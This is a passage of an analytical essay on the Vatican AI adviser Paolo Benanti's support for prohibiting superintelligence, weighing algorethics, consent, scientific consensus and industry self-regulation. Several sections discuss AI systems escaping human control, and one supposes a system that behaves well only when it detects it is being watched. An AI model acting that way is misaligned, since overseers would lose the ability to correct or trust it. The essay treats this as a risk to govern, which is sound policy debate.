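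Tegmark evidently thought that Leo still needed persuading. He told Religion News Service that he would be "delighted" if the Pope wrote an encyclical making clear that AI should be "our tool, not our master". He also asked why a company could release superintelligence without meeting any requirements when even a new pasta dish needs a safety check. According to Trinity College Dublin, Leo took part in the discussion and reaffirmed Francis's call for a single international agreement on the use of AI. The appeal also called for a treaty, but an agreement on the use of AI need not prohibit the development of any system.

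The Holy See's own documents were more cautious. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI from January 2025, mentions superintelligence only as something that "some even argue" AGI could one day become. A later text from the International Theological Commission, *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, warns that AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". William Jones quotes it in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, where he urges Leo to go further. Jones presents opposition to building superintelligence as Benanti's "own view" and concedes that the Holy See had so far put little emphasis on catastrophic risk. He works for the institute that organised the statement, so he had good reason to claim the Vatican's support if he could. Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026, did not take up superintelligence either.

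### Benanti's own case

Benanti explained his reasons two months after signing, in an opinion piece for Transformer, a publication about AI. (Transformer disclosed when it covered the statement that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher.) Wiaterek, in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*, dates the piece to two days before Christmas Eve (22 December 2025). She calls it "an insider's view" and notes that people concerned with AI safety were still waiting for an official document from the Holy See.

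Benanti's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* begins with the nature of intelligence. For a Christian, he writes, human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty. These belong to the soul and do not come from "probabilistic computation", however good the imitation. He adds that subjective experience is probably not "Turing-computable", meaning that no step-by-step computer procedure could produce it. He had once said that the moral law must be computable. The two claims are compatible if engineers can give a machine limits that reflect human judgement without giving it that judgement.

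He concludes from this that AI must remain a tool. If a machine has no wisdom or moral understanding, people who let it direct them are submitting to what he calls a "lifeless authority". He had made the same complaint about algorithmic oracles, and here he applies it to a much more powerful system. His objection would hold even if the system gave excellent answers, because it would still have no rightful claim to rule.

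He then writes, in the same words as the September appeal, that it is "morally unacceptable" to build systems that nobody can control or to hand them too many critical decisions. He concludes that superintelligence must not go ahead without "clear public consent" and a broad and verified scientific consensus that companies can build it "safely and controllably". This follows the Italian version of the appeal, which sets an easier test by asking whether superintelligence can be built safely, and which calls for "clear" but not "broad" consent. He may have been working from that text, since most of the article follows the appeal closely, including on legal personhood, lethal decisions, surveillance, data workers, the environment and a binding treaty.

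Benanti's argument about control does not depend on his beliefs about the soul. A machine without a soul could still escape its makers' control, as he had recognised in 2023, and an atheist who thinks that minds are a kind of computation could accept both of his conditions. One reader objected in a comment on the article that beliefs about souls are no guide to what AI will be able to do, and might lead people to underestimate it. The warning is fair, but Benanti allows that AI might match human performance and denies only that this would make it a moral subject.

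Benanti leaves it to the people who want to build superintelligence to show that it would be safe, which is a reasonable way to treat a danger that might be irreversible. He does not argue that it would be uncontrollable or offer technical reasons to expect this, and his approach spares him from settling a dispute among computer scientists.

His second condition, public consent, is harder to fit with his premises. Consent can show that nobody imposed the technology on the public, but a majority might willingly hand over decisions that Benanti thinks people must keep. If it is wrong to delegate too much to a machine, their consent does not obviously make it right. Benanti had worried about this kind of deference in *Oracoli*.

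In the article, Benanti does not forecast when superintelligence might arrive or estimate the probability of extinction. He also does not mention the October statement, his signature on it, or his earlier remarks in which he sounded less worried, such as his description of AGI as a subject for fortune-tellers.

He does not seem to have explained his signature anywhere else. The institute's press release includes comments from about a dozen other supporters but none from him. In 2026 he discussed the Pope's encyclical at length in Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown* and said the problem was the concentration of computational power in a few private hands. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned superintelligence.

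## Whether algorethics leads to a prohibition

Benanti has said so little about his signature that readers have to work out how it fits with algorethics. They can see his support for the prohibition as his old principles applied to an extreme case, or as a sign that he had changed his mind about what to ask of AI developers.

### The case for continuity

Algorethics requires that people be able to understand what a system does, correct it when it goes wrong and answer for the result. Nobody could correct a system that had escaped human control. Anyone who accepts the requirement therefore seems bound to oppose building such a system, even without an opinion on when it might arrive.

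The Rome Call's six principles offer a way to check this. A system that outperforms its makers at nearly everything and that nobody can switch off or redirect would most plainly violate the principle of responsibility, because a company can hardly take responsibility for choices it has no power to influence. The bank in the loan example can reverse a refusal, but the makers of this system could not reverse its decisions. The system would also violate the principle of security, since it could evade its operators. Reliability is less clear, because a machine could reliably pursue the wrong goal. That principle rules out the system only if "reliably" means doing what people want.

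The other three principles do not settle whether algorethics leads to a prohibition, so the case for continuity depends largely on responsibility. A machine could be transparent and still be out of control, just as meteorologists understand a hurricane fairly well but cannot stop it. It could also be impartial and share its benefits with everyone. A machine that ruled humanity wisely and fairly might satisfy most of the Rome Call, which suggests that the drafters did not have loss of control in mind.

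Benanti's rule that a machine in doubt should stop and refer the decision to a person better supports a prohibition. If the rule also applied to developers, a laboratory that could not establish that its next system would be safe would have to stop and refer the decision to someone else. The October statement calls for roughly this, with scientists and the public making the decision.

Algorethics rules out uncontrollable systems, but it does not show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The statement avoids having to show this by requiring developers to prove that they can control the system before they build it. This burden of proof is new, since under the Rome Call a company could go ahead as long as it promised to build well. But Benanti had defended a similar burden in 2023, when he said that Europeans had to assess risky products before letting them enter the market.

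### The case for change

The evidence that algorethics does not lead to a prohibition comes mostly from what Benanti said before September 2025. He had called AGI a subject for fortune-tellers, and as late as July he said that the question was not whether to allow or prevent a technology. When Heuer asked him about existential risks, he began with the club that people picked up 10,000 years ago and said that AI, too, could be a tool or "easily be weaponized". A club does good or harm depending on who holds it, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for prohibiting an uncontrollable machine, which is the danger that nobody would control it. Benanti had noticed that danger in 2023 but had not based a demand on it.

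Benanti's views changed more on what the law should forbid than on whether law was needed. Although he first promoted voluntary principles, he never believed that the industry could regulate itself, and the Rome Call supported legal regulation of riskier technologies. His earlier limits mostly concerned what people do with AI, such as exploiting the vulnerable or spreading fakes. The 2025 texts would stop people from building superintelligence, even with good intentions. A company accused of misusing a facial recognition system can change how it uses the system, but no company could comply with a ban on development by promising to use the technology responsibly.

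The change in timing is easier to reconcile with his earlier views. Someone who thinks nobody knows when AGI will arrive can still want a law now, because governments may not have time to write one later. But a law must also identify what it forbids. If experts disagree as widely about AGI as Benanti told Pisa they did, legislators will find it hard to define which systems to prohibit. Benanti's reasons have therefore changed less than his demands.

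### Whether the argument needs the soul

Benanti's article for Transformer makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that machines without souls have no rightful authority over people. The second is that nobody may build a superintelligence until somebody has shown that people could control it.

Only the argument about control leads to the prohibition that Benanti signed. If the trouble with superintelligence were that it had no soul, safety research would not help, and it would make no sense to lift the prohibition once scientists agreed the technology was safe. The argument about authority is also more an objection to obeying the machine than to building it. A laboratory could create a superintelligence, keep it under control and use it only to design batteries, without anyone submitting to a lifeless authority. That argument still matters to Benanti because people might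 defer to a perfectly controllable system out of laziness or awe.

Some readers of Transformer objected to Benanti's refusal to give AI any rights. One thought it unwise to torture something just because you believe it has no soul. Another accused him of condemning future superintelligent beings to "eternal slavery" before anyone had investigated what they were. Benanti wrote that rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. As stated, this test is awkward for a Catholic theologian, because newborn babies have rights but cannot yet perform duties. He could reply that babies belong to a kind of being that normally develops these capacities, but he would then need to show that no machine could ever belong to such a kind.

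His critics' concern supports the prohibition by giving another reason to wait. If a superintelligence might be able to suffer, its makers would risk wronging it as well as endangering everyone else.

### A ban on a machine that does not exist

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the whole debate is about the wrong thing. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had warned in September 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to program better versions of themselves, which he dismisses as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. But the idea's age is not evidence against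 it, since a prediction nobody could act on in 1965 can become a research plan once machines can write software.

If Newport is right all the same, a prohibition would forbid something that nobody can do. That would be pointless but do little direct harm. The more serious problem is that legislators who spend a year on superintelligence have less time to address surveillance or biased credit scoring.

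In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Campaigners who warn about superintelligence may help to advertise these leaders' power, but those who call for a prohibition at least deny that the technology is inevitable. In his article, Benanti likewise asks scientists and civil society to examine the systems' limitations and "break the spell of technological inevitability".

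He also has a good answer to the charge that superintelligence distracts from present harms. The Fraternity appeal covers monopolies, surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres as well as superintelligence, and most of his article is about harms that do not require superintelligence, including social scoring and designs that foster addiction or delusion. The charge fits the October statement better, because its one sentence asks only for the prohibition. Someone worried mainly about present harms could reasonably have signed the September appeal but declined to sign the October statement.

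### Acting before the evidence is in

In a comment on the article, a reader who had written an essay on why regulating AI felt premature asked Benanti whether a period of observation might protect human agency better than early, binding limits. He argued that any regulation contains assumptions about what a system can do, how it causes harm and where someone could intervene. If lawmakers guess wrong, they may appear to control the technology while making it harder to learn how it behaves. He also doubted that AI resembled nuclear weapons, for which a single failure would be intolerable, since most AI systems in December 2025 were still narrow, fragile and subject to human oversight.

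For most AI this is sensible advice. A bank can try out a scoring rule, find that it treats some applicants unfairly, and change it. The prohibition doesn't cover such systems. It applies where the first serious mistake might be irreversible, so that people would learn from it too late. Benanti takes this view when he calls it irresponsible to rush ahead without assurances of safety. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) is more direct, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

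Neither the appeal nor Benanti's article accounts for the people who could die because of a delay. Suppose a ten-year delay would forgo medical advances that could have saved 50 million lives, but would lower by one percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. The delay would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be justified. If it lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, it would save 40 million and would not be justified. These figures are invented, but anyone who defends the delay by its consequences needs some estimate of this kind, and Benanti does not give one. He would probably reject the calculation, because he considers it wrong in itself to build something uncontrollable. That makes his position firmer, but less persuasive to people who do not share his view of morality.

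### Who decides that the conditions hold

Even people who accept the prohibition may disagree about when it should end. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean two-thirds of the relevant scientists or nearly all of them, and it is not obvious which scientists are relevant. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI have a conflict of interest, because they work for companies that would profit if the prohibition ended. Governments could exclude them, but would then lose their expertise. The independent scientific panel that the UN advisory body proposed in 2024 could collect and publish the evidence, but its members would still have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

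Public consent raises harder problems. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Kenya, who have no vote there. A referendum in every country would let each government obstruct or manipulate the result. An opinion poll is easier to organise, but a single accident or an effective advertising campaign can change people's minds.

Supporters can fairly reply that laws often begin with a vague standard. A legislature requires aircraft to be safe, and regulators then work out how much stress a wing must withstand. But engineers can bend a wing until it breaks without harming anybody. Nobody has an equivalent test for a system that might behave well only when it detects people watching. Until somebody invents one, scientists who disagree about whether such a system is safe will also disagree about what would count as evidence.

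Regulators would also need a measurable stand-in for superintelligence, such as the computing power used in training or the results of capability tests. Hildebrandt's point about justice in lending applies here too, because regulators could choose among several measures, and each would let through some dangerous systems or stop some harmless ones. Benanti's experience with algorethics should have made him especially alert to this difficulty, but he has not proposed a measure.

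### Microsoft's superintelligence team

Microsoft was one of the first companies to sign the Rome Call. On 6 November 2025, fifteen days after the Future of Life Institute launched its statement, the company announced a superintelligence team. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits.

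It did not break the Rome Call by doing this. None of the six principles forbids a company from building a more capable system, and Suleyman's description is consistent with the document. This damages the case for voluntary principles more than a violation would have, because it shows that a company can pursue the technology Benanti wants to prohibit and still keep every promise it made to him.

The definition also matters for Suleyman's plans, because he expected much of the work to focus on particular fields, such as medical diagnosis. A program that diagnosed disease better than any doctor but could do little else would not be a superintelligence by the institute's definition, which requires superiority across most or all cognitive tasks. Microsoft could argue that the prohibition did not cover such a program, and an inspector would have to find out whether the underlying model was really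 that narrow.

Some people inside the industry now concede that companies cannot restrain themselves. *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Olah appeared beside Pope Leo at the launch of *Magnifica humanitas* in May 2026. Wagman also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk and thinks people like him should not decide the technology's future. These admissions support Benanti's turn to law, though Anthropic has continued to build more capable models.

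In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) makes a similar complaint about moral appeals, including the Pope's. He wants governments to enforce competition law, regulate autonomous weapons and invest public money in AI that extends human abilities instead of imitating them. Governments already have the legal tools for much of this, but a prohibition on superintelligence would require rival states to agree on a new treaty and trust each other to keep it.

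One of Benanti's readers asked, "How are you going to stop it?" The October statement cannot compel a laboratory to do anything, and neither can the Rome Call. But the Rome Call asked companies to make promises, which the least scrupulous could decline to make, while the October statement calls for a prohibition, which would apply to those companies too if governments ever adopted it.

### What Benanti stressed in 2026

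Benanti has since spent much of his time on a different problem. In June 2026 he published an essay in the journal Nature about *Magnifica humanitas*, which did not take up superintelligence. According to Zeale, a Catholic news outlet, he recommended the encyclical to scientists as "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf". He objected that a few private companies make decisions about systems billions of people use, and cited predictive algorithms in policing and criminal sentencing as examples of machines taking over human judgements. He called self-regulation "more an abdication of responsibility than governance" and accused scientists who claim to be neutral of complicity.

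He compared the encyclical to earlier popes' encyclicals responding to Nazism and Stalinism, and wrote that it was "ringing the same civilizational alarm bell". But Zeale's account of the essay contains no call to prohibit superintelligence, and the alarm is about who holds power over AI.

The two concerns overlap only partly. A company that built a superintelligence and proved it could control the system would meet the scientific condition in the October statement. It would also have more power than any private body has ever had, which is what Benanti fears in the Nature essay. Only the requirement of public support could still stop it. Public support is therefore the condition that best reflects his most consistent worry, although it is also the hardest to measure.

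He returned to this theme in September, in an interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag. Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes* (2026) reports that he wanted neither to condemn nor to worship AI, and that his question was "How much is too much?" He gave the example of a customer who pays 1,500 euros for a mobile phone's hardware but receives only a licence for its software, so the manufacturer keeps control over how the customer can use the phone. Benanti said that this shift of power was overwhelming democratic institutions. He thought the problem was how people regulate the technology, and he feared natural stupidity and the people who control AI more than AI itself.

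He had made the same joke about stupidity in November 2023, almost two years before he signed. The Kathpress report contains nothing that would have seemed out of place then, and mentions neither superintelligence nor a ban. It is a short summary of a longer interview, so these omissions prove little by themselves. But the Nature essay, as Zeale describes it, and his interview with Decode39 follow the same pattern. In October the Australian Catholic University billed him as the special guest at a panel in Melbourne, and its notice, *Knowledge & Humanity* (2026), likewise advertised a discussion of AI and the common good.

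Benanti does not appear to have withdrawn his support for the prohibition, but he no longer emphasises it. He may regard it as one item in a longer programme, much as the Fraternity appeal presented it. His work may also influence what he talks about, since an adviser to the Pope who is asked about a new encyclical will naturally discuss its contents. Compact suggests that the Vatican has reason to be careful with the subject, because superintelligence is a contested concept and later developments might contradict anything the Church said about it too soon.

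Pope Leo has taken a middle position. On a flight back from France in September 2026, he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that people could not just sit back (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). A month later, he said in a speech that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI and, "when necessary, reject its applications" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). A government could reject every harmful application of AI and still allow a laboratory to develop superintelligence, so the Pope has not yet asked for the prohibition that his adviser endorsed.
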